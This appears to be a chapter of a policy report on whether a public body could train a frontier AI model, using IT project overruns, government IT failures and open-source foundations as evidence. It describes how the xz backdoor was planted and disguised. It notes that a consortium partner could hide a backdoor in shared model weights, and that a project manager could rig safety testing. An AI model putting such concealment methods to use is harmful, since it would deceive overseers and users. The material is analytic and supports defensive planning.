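Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, compared the estimated and final costs of 4,677 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. They asked 367 firms for their records. Only 29 agreed, but some of these were consultancies and software suppliers with data on many clients. They also obtained the records of 104 federal agencies through the US freedom of information law.

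The median project cost what its owners had estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns. But the average cost was 1.8 times the estimate, because 495 projects, about 11 percent, cost more than double their estimates. In the worst case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. Human height has thin tails: many people are 10 percent taller than average, but nobody is twice as tall. With fat tails, as in the distribution of wealth, extreme values are uncommon but large enough to dominate the total. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a curve known as a power law to the projects that cost more than twice their estimates. Together with the figure of 11 percent, it gives

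chance of costing more than x times the estimate ≈ 0.106 × (x ÷ 2)⁻¹·³

for any x above 2. Each doubling of x reduces the chance by only about 60 percent, so roughly 4 percent of projects cost more than four times the estimate and nearly 2 percent more than eight times. Beyond ten times, the real projects did even worse than the curve.

On this curve, projects that more than double in cost average 8.7 times their estimates. They account for about half of the overall average of 1.8, while the other 89 percent of projects average almost exactly their budgets. Hardly any project therefore has an overrun close to the overall average. That average is also unstable. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found a mean overrun of only 27 percent among 1,471 projects. The mix of projects may explain part of the difference, but a larger sample is also more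 likely to include a catastrophic overrun.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that extreme overruns occur because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one part forces changes in others. They simulated a project with 300 components, about half of them unconnected and two with very many connections. A randomly chosen component went over budget and passed its overrun to every component linked to it. Over 5,000 runs, total costs followed a power law much like the one found in real projects. But the simulation allowed a single component to overrun by up to 280 times its budget, so it is evidence only that connections could produce the pattern.

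The true record is probably worse than these figures. The sample leaves out cancelled projects and the cost of running a system after it is finished. Firms that keep careful records and agree to share them are also likely to be better managed than most.

### Are public projects worse?

The same researchers give separate figures for the two sectors.

| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,748 | 2,759 |
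| Median estimate | $0.4m | $1.7m |
| Median cost ÷ estimate | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Average cost ÷ estimate | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Worst cost ÷ estimate | 280 | 240 |

The public average looks much worse, but one project can move these averages. The $1,500 job was private, and without it the private average would fall from 1.4 to about 1.2. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the tails of the US government's projects and the firms' projects. The comparison probably also makes the private sector look better than it is, because 92 percent of the firms they approached did not take part, whereas the law required federal agencies to disclose their records.

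Hart and colleagues' model predicts that public provision costs more. These figures cannot properly test that prediction, because they compare each project's cost with its own estimate and not with what the other sector would have charged. They do suggest that private ownership does not protect against disastrous IT projects.

*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) has the best figures on large public IT projects, based on 1,355 of them with an average budget of $130 million. The typical project kept to its budget and took 24 percent longer than planned. But 18 percent went more than a quarter over budget, and half of these cost at least 2.3 times their budget. Each extra year of a project's length added about four percentage points to the average overrun. Projects that their own staff described as unique were three times as likely to be among the expensive outliers.

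The 1994 CHAOS report by the Standish Group, a consultancy, gave much worse figures, counting only 16 percent of software projects as successes and putting the average cost overrun at 189 percent. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, most academic claims of a "software crisis" rely on this one report. Jorgensen and Molokken-Ostvold compared the 189 percent figure with other surveys in *How large are software cost overruns?* (2006) and doubted that it was typical. Other critics, cited in *Double Whammy* (2013), argue that the sample was skewed towards failures and that Standish was secretive about its data.

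The definitions are also poor. Standish judged success by whether a project met its original estimates of cost, time and functions. *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef) points out that this measures the quality of the forecast more than the quality of the software. A manager can meet the standard by padding the estimate. CHAOS is weak evidence that a public AI project would fail.

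### A forecast for a €10 billion project

Planners can use past overruns to predict the cost of a new project, a method known as reference-class forecasting. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), it grew out of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research on decisions under uncertainty. The forecaster finds similar past projects, measures how far their costs strayed from the estimates, and assumes that the new project will behave like one of them, rather than adding up the tasks in the plan. The forecaster then adjusts for anything that makes the new project more or less risky than the past ones. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) notes that the allowances for optimism in the British government's official appraisal guidance came from such forecasts.

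Suppose that a government plans to spend €10 billion over three years on a public AI project, and takes past IT projects as the reference class. The typical outcome is that the project costs €10 billion and finishes almost nine months late. The chances of a much higher bill are:

| Final cost above | Chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| €12.5bn | 18% | Budzier and Flyvbjerg |
| €20bn | 11% | Flyvbjerg and colleagues |
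| €23bn | 9% | Both |
| €50bn | 3% | Flyvbjerg and colleagues' curve |

To be about 80 percent sure of having enough money, a government would set aside €12.5 billion. The two samples give very similar results at €23 billion, but they are not independent because both include US federal projects.

Some adjustments lower the estimated risk and others raise it. Most of the money would go on chips and data centres, and only 14 percent of the IT infrastructure projects in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's sample became expensive outliers. But 41 percent of the data management projects did, and preparing trillions of tokens of training text is somewhat similar work. The staff would also surely call the project unique, which is another reason to raise the estimate.

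This forecast deserves little confidence. The largest budget in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' sample was $594 million, about a twentieth of €10 billion. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) acknowledges that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technology, but still recommends the method for such projects. The method can also fail for familiar kinds of project. Forecasters raised the estimate for Edinburgh's tram from £320 million to £400 million, which should have left only a 20 percent risk of an overrun. The tram opened in 2014 on a shortened route and cost more than £770 million. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) also concedes that a forecast from past cases may miss an outcome more extreme than any of them.

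A model-training project that runs short of money can train a smaller model instead of overspending, so the cost forecast doesn't predict how good the model would be. Even the typical delay would leave the project further behind the frontier, which, at the pace Epoch AI measures, advances by about 10 points on its capabilities index in nine months.

Cost statistics also miss some failures in ordinary IT projects. The FBI abandoned its Virtual Case File, so a sample of finished projects would exclude it. Managers of Canada's Phoenix pay system reduced its scope to fit the budget, so it might well appear in such a sample as a success. Official investigations show more clearly what went wrong.

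### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov is the website where people in most US states buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency of the US health department (HHS), managed the project. The department's auditor, the Office of Inspector General (2017), interviewed 86 people for a case study of it.

No single person led the HealthCare.gov project. CMS awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Federal Marketplace*, and tried to integrate the work itself, although few of its staff had experience with a project that large. After outside advisers twice recommended a single leader, the agency gave the job to its chief operating officer, who was already busy running CMS. It did not formally announce the appointment, though some staff told the auditors that "the group sort of knew."

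The most damaging decision was to launch on 1 October 2013 without finishing the tests. CMS never tested the system end to end because the parts arrived too late. The law required only that insurance cover begin by 1 January 2014, but some staff believed it required the October launch. Officials also feared a delay would help the law's opponents in Congress repeal it.

Between July 2011 and July 2013 the agency received 18 written warnings. One consultancy's reports went only to the technical staff, while another's recommendations went only to senior officials. As the problems grew, staff became reluctant to report them, largely because they believed they would succeed in the end. One official recalled sitting in meetings with superiors who did not know that the project was in serious trouble.

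On HealthCare.gov's first day, 250,000 people tried to use the site at once, five times as many as the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services had planned for. The site began to fail within two hours, and only six people chose a plan that day. The software also contributed to the failure by querying its database more than 100 times for some operations that needed only one or two requests.

The recovery took two months. The government brought in engineers from leading technology firms, put one experienced manager in charge, and had officials and contractors work as a single team. They measured the site's performance continuously and fixed the most important faults first. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan. For the second period, CMS cut about half of the planned features and postponed others that were not ready.

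The estimated value of the six main contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million. Some of the increase paid for extra work. But CMS had agreed to reimburse the costs of CGI Federal, the main software contractor, so it had to pay the company to fix its own defects. CGI Federal's contract alone grew from $58 million to $207 million.

### England's National Programme for IT

The National Programme for IT was supposed to give every National Health Service (NHS) patient in England an electronic care record. It began in 2002 with an original budget of about £6 billion. According to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), the health department awarded five ten-year contracts worth about £5 billion to Accenture, BT, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) and Fujitsu. The companies were to install basic systems almost everywhere by the end of 2007 and finish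 by 2010.

The main damage to the NHS IT programme came from buying standard systems centrally for hospitals that worked in different ways and had not asked for them. Auditors were reporting delays by 2006. In UK Parliament's *IT in the NHS report* (2009), Edward Leigh, chairman of the Public Accounts Committee, called the risks "as serious as ever" and said that many NHS staff remained unenthusiastic. He also warned that taxpayers might have to pay the suppliers even if hospitals refused the software.

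Leigh's successor, Margaret Hodge, said in UK Parliament's *NHS IT report* (2011) that the department had spent £2.7 billion on care records and could not demonstrate the benefits. She said a one-size-fits-all system for the NHS was "a massive risk" and had proved unworkable. The government announced that year that it was dismantling the programme, but existing contracts kept costing money. The Independent reported a later official forecast of £9.8 billion for the whole programme, which left out some future costs. CSC's system was meant for 220 hospital trusts and other NHS bodies, but the department expected only 22 to take it.

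The project did bring some benefits, which Silicon UK's *Taxpayer To Continue Bankrolling "Dismantled" NHS IT Project* put at £3.7 billion. The warnings came years before the cancellation, but by then the government had committed to ten-year contracts. A public AI project that promised every member country the same model on the same terms could similarly struggle to get them to use it.

### The FBI's two attempts

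In 2001 the FBI hired the contractor SAIC to build a web interface for its old case management software. After the attacks of 11 September, it decided to replace the software with a new system, the Virtual Case File, on an accelerated schedule. In *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General traced the project's failure to this period. The FBI had expanded the project without settling what the system should do, and had signed contracts that lacked firm milestones.

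SAIC delivered the first version of the FBI's Virtual Case File in December 2003, but the FBI rejected it because of 17 unresolved problems. The inspector general had told Congress that the plan to finish in 2004 was doubtful, yet the FBI kept revising the schedule before abandoning the project in March 2005. According to *Who Killed the Virtual Case File?*, the FBI had committed $170 million, including $105 million for code that it could not use. The total was nearly $51 million more than the first estimate. The article blames the FBI as well as SAIC, because the bureau lacked the technical and management skills to supervise the work.

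The replacement, Sentinel, started in much the same way. According to *Sentinel Audit II* (2006), Lockheed Martin was to build it in four phases by December 2009 for a total of $425 million. The Niskanen Center's *Sentinel, or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk* lists more than 20 bodies that oversaw or advised the project, most of them inside the FBI and the Justice Department. Sentinel still fell behind, and in July 2010 the FBI ordered Lockheed Martin to stop work.

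The FBI then took over management of Sentinel. Its chief information officer, Chad Fulgham, had come from the bank Lehman Brothers and hired a former colleague as chief technology officer, according to InformationWeek's *FBI Sentinel Case Management System Actually Over Budget*. They switched to agile development, in which a team builds and tests a system in short cycles instead of delivering it in a few large parts. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that the FBI expected to finish by September 2011 for about $33 million more.

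Sentinel went into service in July 2012, ten months after that date, and agents finally had a working system. Its budget had risen from $425 million to $451 million, and reached $551 million two years later because of running costs and new features. This is one of the few cases in which the same agency tried the same task with and without its own technical leaders. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI had also learned from the first attempt and reused the parts that Lockheed Martin had finished.

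### Phoenix, Canada's pay system

The Phoenix payroll system was meant to pay 290,000 Canadian federal employees and save C$70 million a year. In 2012 IBM, the main contractor, quoted C$274 million to build and install it, but the government had approved only C$155 million in 2009. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes how the three executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the handling of retroactive pay, and shortened the rollout instead of asking for more money.

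The executives also failed to test the remaining functions properly. The auditors checked 111 functions that were supposed to be ready at launch. Thirty were missing, and a fifth of the rest had failed their tests and nobody retested them. The executives cancelled a trial in one department because the system had major defects and rescheduling the trial would have delayed the launch.

Thirteen days before Phoenix launched in February 2016, the consultancy Gartner advised starting with a few departments and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives ignored this advice. They had commissioned a separate review, helped to write its questions and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. That review concluded that Phoenix was ready. The department's most senior civil servant heard about the project only from these executives.

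A year after the launch of the Phoenix payroll system, about half of the employees had errors in their pay. A senior official put the cost of fixing the problems at C$5.1 billion, according to iNFOnews' *Fixing problems with Phoenix payroll system cost taxpayers $5.1 billion* (2025). That is more than 40 times the C$119 million that the executives had saved by cutting the project to fit its budget.

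The theory of soft budgets predicts that public managers will overspend because they expect a rescue. The Phoenix executives instead treated their budget as fixed, with much worse results. A fixed budget protects the public only if someone also checks what the money buys.

Canada is now replacing Phoenix with Dayforce, for about C$4.2 billion. In *Opening Statement of Karen Hogan, Auditor General of Canada*, Hogan (2026) told a parliamentary committee that the managers were working to ensure accurate pay. But the government had been slow to simplify its pay rules, and more than 233,000 pay transactions remained unresolved in September 2025. In January 2026 the department cut three years from the schedule. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026), it must watch for the risks of a shorter schedule to avoid repeating Phoenix's problems.

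### Aadhaar, a success with victims

India's identity system, Aadhaar, is larger than any of these. It gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. In 2009 the government created an authority to run the system and appointed Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, to lead it. The authority issued the first number in September 2010 and the billionth in 2016.

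Several choices made this easier. The authority collected only a few facts about each person, such as name, address and date of birth, and left decisions about benefits to other agencies. It recruited experienced engineers to design the system and then paid outside organisations to enrol people. It hired three competing suppliers for the hardest technical task, checking whether a new applicant had already enrolled under another name, and sent more work to those that performed better. It also enrolled people gradually, so early faults affected relatively few of them.

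Enrolling a billion people in Aadhaar was a remarkable engineering success, but the system harmed some of the people who depended on it. In the state of Jharkhand, fingerprint checks at ration shops cut off poor families who had not linked their Aadhaar numbers to their ration cards. Worn fingerprints and bad internet connections caused failures elsewhere. In 2018 a newspaper reporter bought access to residents' personal details for 500 rupees. Later that year, India's Supreme Court upheld the system but restricted its use by private companies.

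### Which causes would carry over

A project that trains a language model would share some of these difficulties and avoid others.

| Cause | Where it did damage | In a public model-training project |
|---|---|---|
| Split authority | HealthCare.gov, the NHS programme | Likely, especially with several governments |
| Too few engineers on staff | HealthCare.gov, Virtual Case File | Likely, unless pay is competitive |
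| Fixed deadline | HealthCare.gov, Phoenix | Likely |
| Suppressed bad news | HealthCare.gov, Phoenix | Less likely in pretraining than in safety testing |
| Changing requirements | HealthCare.gov, Virtual Case File | Likely, because the frontier moves |
| Old systems to replace | Phoenix, Virtual Case File | Mostly avoidable |
| Complicated legal rules | HealthCare.gov, Phoenix | Mostly avoidable, apart from rights to data |
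| Huge numbers of users on day one | HealthCare.gov, Phoenix | Avoidable by limiting access at first |

Much of the trouble in government IT projects came from causes that an AI project could avoid. Phoenix had to apply decades of negotiated pay rules correctly to every employee every two weeks, and HealthCare.gov had to check applicants against the records of several agencies. Pretraining has no comparable requirements, and a team can restart a failed run from a saved copy without the public noticing. Legal work can still delay a model, as GPT-NL's long negotiations with publishers show.

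Deadlines are harder to avoid, because politicians may promise a national model by a certain date and grants of computing time expire, as BigScience's did. BigScience's rush to train BLOOM did little harm because the model was weak. The closest parallel to rushing a dangerous model is what happened to security at HealthCare.gov and Phoenix.

A week before HealthCare.gov opened, the chief information security officer at CMS warned that its main system had not had enough security testing. Three days later, the head of the agency signed a six-month permit to operate it, on condition that testing continue after the launch. Canada's federal pay system, Phoenix, went live with security risks that the responsible department knew were high and did not plan to fix until ten months later. It soon leaked employees' personal information. In both cases officials cut corners though they had no profit to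 gain, which fits the prediction that public operators do worse when their political leaders demand speed.

Bad news would be hard to conceal during pretraining, because everyone on the team can watch the loss and see when a run stalls. Safety tests leave more room for judgement. A manager who chose the testers, wrote their questions and decided which results reached the minister could get a favourable report on a dangerous model, much as the Phoenix executives got one on a broken pay system. Sentinel's long list of overseers suggests that adding committees is a poor remedy. Phoenix lacked a reviewer who did not answer to the project's managers and could speak directly to the person with the power to stop the project.

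### Buyers more than builders

Contractors wrote most of the software in these four failures, so the projects are mainly evidence of how well governments buy technology, and only indirectly of how well they build it. This supports Sitaraman and Pascal's reading of HealthCare.gov, that a government without its own experts cannot tell whether its contractors are doing a good job. A month before the launch, CGI Federal showed CMS pictures of its software instead of the live demonstration the agency had asked for. Officials with more technical experience would probably have recognised this as a warning sign.

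In both recoveries and in Aadhaar, a public body gave capable engineers real authority, but it also recruited people from industry and kept using contractors. HealthCare.gov's rescuers came for a national emergency, and some stayed only for months. A frontier AI project would need such people for years, and AI companies can pay them far more than Lehman Brothers or a government website project did.

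Even with better engineers, a public AI institution would still need to buy well, since most of the money would go to private suppliers. The national laboratories have shown that public bodies can buy well when their own staff understand what they are ordering. The agencies behind Phoenix and the Virtual Case File had no such staff, and a new AI institution might not have them at first.

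## Open-source foundations

The most successful software without a corporate owner comes from open-source projects, which publish their code and let anyone change and redistribute it. Linux, the operating system kernel that Linus Torvalds started as a student in 1991, has run all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers since 2017, including Alps, Frontier and JUPITER. It has competed successfully with commercial rivals for decades, whereas no public language model has matched the companies' best. *AI's Linux Moment* (2023), by the Stanford laboratory Hazy Research, expressed hope that AI could follow Linux's example, but cautioned that AI is more than code. Volunteers and nonprofits have also contributed less to Linux than its reputation suggests.

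### What foundations do

A software foundation is a nonprofit that gives a project a legal home. It owns the project's name and bank account so that no company can take them, and it sets rules for how the project makes decisions. It also pays for shared needs that no one wants to fund alone, such as test servers, security audits and lawyers.

The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after about 300 projects, is a charity that only individuals can join. Contributors who do good work earn the right to change a project's code, and at least three of the people who manage a project must vote for a release. The foundation does not pay anyone to write the software. The Linux Foundation is a trade association whose largest corporate members pay $500,000 a year and choose most of its board. It takes in about $300 million a year, spends 2 or 3 percent of that on the Linux kernel, and employs Linus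 Torvalds and a few other kernel developers.

PyTorch, the software most AI developers use to train their models, came from Meta. In 2022 Meta handed it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, with AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also on the board. Meta's competitors could then build on PyTorch without worrying that Meta would change the terms. Meta went on paying many of the main developers.

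In Hart and colleagues' terms, a foundation has residual control over a project's name and rules but hardly any over the people who work on it. Even its control over the name and rules is weak, because anyone who dislikes its decisions can copy the code and continue under another name.

### Who writes Linux

The best figures on kernel developers come from LWN, a Linux news site. *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) matches the 14,251 changes in that version to the employers of the developers who wrote them, and *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) does the same for the previous version.

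| Author's employer | Linux 6.19 (February 2026) | Linux 7.0 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1% | 10.8% |
| Google | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| AMD | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| Red Hat | 5.8% | 6.5% |
| Qualcomm | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| Other known employers and consultants | 54.0% | 47.1% |
| No employer | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Unknown | 9.8% | 11.7% |

Even if everyone in the unknown group were a volunteer, volunteers would have written only 16 percent of the changes in Linux 7.0. Paid developers were already doing most of the work by 2012, when the Linux Foundation reported their share as 75 percent.

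Companies also employ most of the people who decide which changes go into the Linux kernel. Each part of the kernel has a maintainer, who reviews other people's changes and signs off on those that are good enough. In Linux 6.19, Meta's employees gave 11.8 percent of these sign-offs, Google's gave 9.9 percent, and the Linux Foundation's gave 3.4 percent. No company comes close to a majority, though, and maintainers usually keep the role when they change jobs.

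Linux is good evidence that competing companies can build something together under rules that none of them controls. It is little evidence of whether a public body could build such a thing itself, because the companies supply most of the engineers. Intel and AMD pay for kernel work because their chips are useless without an operating system that supports them.

### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

Most open-source projects have nothing like this support, and three famous security failures show the consequences.

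OpenSSL is a library that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. In 2014 much of the web relied on it, yet it had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. The Heartbleed flaw was in a feature that checks whether a connection is still alive. One computer sends a short text and states its length, and the other sends the text back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or encryption keys. A doctoral student contributed the code at the end of 2011, and the one person who reviewed it missed the mistake. The flaw was in released versions for two years before a Google researcher, Neel Mehta, and engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently.

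Within weeks of the disclosure of Heartbleed, a serious bug in OpenSSL, the Linux Foundation persuaded about a dozen companies to promise at least $100,000 a year each for three years. The new fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative, paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. The sum was trivial for these companies, and they could have paid it at any time before Heartbleed.

Log4j, an Apache project, is a library that Java programs use to keep logs. In 2013 its developers added a feature that replaced certain expressions in a log message with values it looked up. An expression could point to an outside server, and Log4j would fetch code from there and run it. Anyone who could get a program to log text of their choosing, for instance by typing it into a chat window, could take over the computer. Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team reported this flaw, Log4Shell, in November 2021.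 The maintainers were volunteers, and one of the most active, Ralph Goers, had a full-time job elsewhere and three sponsors. They released a fix just over two weeks later, in December, after attacks had begun, and needed three more releases that month to close related holes.

The industry planned a larger response this time. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which had replaced the earlier initiative, proposed spending about $150 million over two years, and companies initially pledged about $30 million. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, a public body that pays to maintain open-source software, later gave Log4j almost €600,000. This is one of the clearest cases of a government helping a widely used software project without trying to run it.

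The 2024 attack on xz, a compression library, exploited the exhaustion of Lasse Collin, who maintained it alone and unpaid. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful changes, while other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and should share the work. Collin, who had written publicly about his mental health problems, made Jia Tan a co-maintainer. In early 2024 Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on many Linux servers. Jia Tan disguised the malicious code as test data and put the script that activated it only in the release packages, not in the public code that others might read. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing a database when he noticed that logins took half a second too long, and he traced the delay to xz. The backdoor had not yet reached the main stable versions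 of Linux.

No large fund for xz followed. OpenSSF warned other projects about similar approaches. That November, GitHub, which hosts most open-source code, began a $1.25 million programme of security grants and training. Germany's fund also announced fellowships for individual maintainers that year, though not only because of xz.

The people who found these flaws all worked for companies, and two of the three discoveries came from paid security research. Open code made the flaws easier to find, but it did not guarantee that anyone would look for them. Having no profit motive did not protect these projects either, because their maintainers had too few people and too little money to do everything that safety required.

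### Pay and workload

OpenSSL and xz were not unusual. In 2024, Tidelift, a company that arranged payments to maintainers, surveyed more than 400 of them. Sixty percent were unpaid, and about one in eight earned most or all of their income from maintenance. The same share, 60 percent, had quit a project or considered it. Maintainers spent 11 percent of their time on security, up from 4 percent in 2021. Tidelift had a commercial interest in the subject, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the true figures could be somewhat better.

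Since then AI has made flaws much easier to find. In early 2026 Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Businesses using a weaker Anthropic model on their own code had made more than 2,100 fixes in three weeks. Anthropic attributed much of the difference to the fact that open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

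By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes, about one in eight. The true number of fixes is higher, since projects often fix flaws without announcing it, and many of the reports were recent. In June, Schneier (2026) had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company released too little detail for anyone to check its figures. Anthropic now publishes the details of each flaw once the disclosure period ends.

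Even Linux, the foundation's best-supported project, has needed a company's help to cope with AI, despite all its paid maintainers. The number of catalogued security flaws fixed in each kernel release has risen from about 500 to more than 1,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Many are trivial, and some reports describe flaws that do not exist. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 changes his team handled for one release were low-priority work prompted by AI. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote in a message that davidgerard quoted on social media. In the same message, he thanked Meta for paying for AI models to review every change.

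Torvalds sees some improvement. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that by November, fixes in one part of the kernel were arriving faster than new reports, though Torvalds thought this was not yet true of most other parts. The same month, Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at Arm, stopped reviewing changes outside the areas he maintains. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the kernel project now handles flaws found by AI in public from the start, because other people's tools soon find the same ones.

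A public AI laboratory would face the same imbalance if outsiders could find ways to misuse its model faster than its staff could block them. It would need to pay people to handle reports of these weaknesses for as long as anyone used the model.

### Why the method transfers only partly

The 14,251 changes in Linux 7.0 came from 2,362 people, an average of about six each. A maintainer can judge most of them separately, accept the good ones and later undo a bad one, so people can join easily and leave without harming the project. Corbet found that 36 percent of the 5,424 developers who first contributed between 2019 and mid-2022 never contributed to a second release, and just under 20 percent were still active in 2025. A team training a large model could not sustain that rate of turnover.

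Pretraining cannot be split up in this way. Suppose ten groups each have enough computing time for 10²⁴ operations. Together they could train one model with 10²⁵. Separately, at the same ratio of text to parameters, they would get ten models, each about a third as large and trained on about a third as much text. Combining them afterwards would not produce the large model. Somebody has to commit all the money and computers to a single design before anyone knows how well it will work.

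Post-training is easier to share. Developers can specialise copies of one model in different tasks and then merge their parameters. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav et al.) found that merging eight large specialised models often produced a model that did better on new tasks than one trained on all the tasks together. Merging worked best when the copies started from a strong model. Volunteers and universities could therefore improve a good base model much as they improve Linux, but somebody would first have to pay to train it.

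Updates also work differently for model weights than for software. When Freund exposed the xz backdoor, Linux distributors withdrew the bad versions within days, and users had good reason to cooperate. Such recalls are never complete. Sonatype, which runs the main public repository of Java libraries, found that about 13 percent of Log4j downloads in 2024 were still of vulnerable versions. But the owner of an insecure server wants the fix, whereas someone who has downloaded a model's weights to design a weapon does not want a safer version. A public developer that released its weights therefore could not rely on updates to prevent the most dangerous uses.

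### The argument for a consortium

Nathan Lambert, a former Ai2 researcher, thinks the companies that use open models will eventually have to pay for them together. In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (Interconnects, April 2026), he argues that as training costs rise and models become more valuable, fewer developers can afford to give their best models away and they have more reason to sell them. But many other companies now depend on open models, and each might gladly pay a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost of one in return for early access or a say in its design, such as its size.

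For now, Nvidia funds much of the work on open models. It was reportedly spending $26 billion on them, according to Nathan Lambert's *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, published in Interconnects. Lambert thinks Nvidia could pull back if its models competed too well with those of its biggest customers, its chip profits fell, or it decided to keep its best model for itself.

Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run in 2026 will cost $1.1 billion. Split into fifty equal shares, that is $22 million each, less than Ai2's yearly grant. But this covers only the final run. If experiments took 82 percent of the computing, as in some of Ai2's work, the total would be about $6.1 billion and each share $122 million. No open-source foundation has raised money on this scale. The Linux Foundation's yearly income would pay for less than a third of the final run.

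Lambert admits his instinct is that the idea will fail, because training a good model requires one team with one set of priorities. Fifty paying members would want different model sizes, languages and skills. One reader commented under the essay that members would also keep their best training methods to themselves.

Free riding is at least as serious a problem, since companies that pay nothing get the finished model too. Suppose 50 companies split the $1.1 billion run equally, paying $22 million each. Early access and a say in the design are worth $60 million to each of ten companies, $30 million to each of another 20, and $15 million to each of the remaining 20. These benefits total $1.5 billion, so the consortium is worth having. But the last 20 companies would do better to leave and wait for the free release, if they expect the others to carry on. Each remaining share then rises to $37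 million, so the middle 20 leave too. The consortium then collapses, because the last ten would have to pay $110 million each.

Charging each company according to its benefit would prevent this, but companies would have a reason to understate how much they benefit. Companies could also agree that nobody pays until enough of them have signed. Linux has a protection against free-riding that a model would mostly lack. A company that keeps its kernel changes private has to adapt them to every new release, about every ten weeks, so contributing them is usually cheaper. Governments can solve part of the problem by paying from taxes, which domestic companies can't avoid by waiting for others to pay, but other countries could still free-ride.

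### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organisations that IBM and Meta started in 2023, is attempting something similar with a larger role for governments and universities. In its Project Tapestry, partners would jointly train a base model, and each could then adapt a copy that it fully owned. Partners with sensitive data would train on their own computers and send back only the changes to the model's parameters. BharatGen, the Indian consortium, was among the first to join.

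About 30 researchers and officials met in Paris in May 2026 to plan Project Tapestry. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes how they borrowed from open-source practice. Reviewers would approve each partner's changes, keep a record of them and undo those that turned out badly. This will be much harder than reviewing code. A kernel maintainer can read a change and see what it does, but nobody can tell from a list of altered parameters whether a partner has improved the model's Hindi or planted a backdoor. Anthony Annunziata of IBM, who closed both days of the meeting, thought the partners had enough resources between them and that the main challenge would be organising the collaboration.

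The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports the first results, from September 2026. Sites in India, Australia and the United States trained models together without moving their training data. When the sites combined their work half as often, with the same total training, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had faster hardware than the Australian one, so it finished early and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. When one site lost its connection, the others carried on. The project also trained a model on material from particular cultures, which changed its answers to values surveys but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

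These were small demonstrations, and the AI Alliance deserves credit for publishing what went wrong. It planned to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale one no earlier than summer 2027, if it could find the computers, data and money.

### The largest model trained across separate sites

A large training run can be split across several data centres that are far apart. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and Google has done the same with its Gemini models. But each company owned or controlled every site and could connect them with very fast links.

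Separate organisations usually have only ordinary internet connections between them. A model with 72 billion parameters fills 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and sending that over a one-gigabit connection takes 19 minutes. Sites on such connections therefore combine their work only occasionally, as in federated learning, and compress the changes heavily before sending them.

As of March 2026, the largest documented run of this kind had produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Anyone with suitable processors could join, and participants earned cryptocurrency for useful work, which was one way to address the free-rider problem. Training on about 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a little more than BLOOM needed and about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Its developers reported that it performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had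 released in 2023.

Covenant-72B shows that strangers can train a respectable model together, but the model is nearly three years behind the frontier. If Tapestry closes that gap, its ownership rules will create a safety problem. Tapestry's chief architect, Christopher Nguyễn, wants a guarantee that partners can never "have things yanked" from them because someone else changed strategy. This would protect a small country from losing access to its model, as allied governments lost access to Fable 5, but it would also prevent the consortium from taking back a model that turned out to be dangerous.

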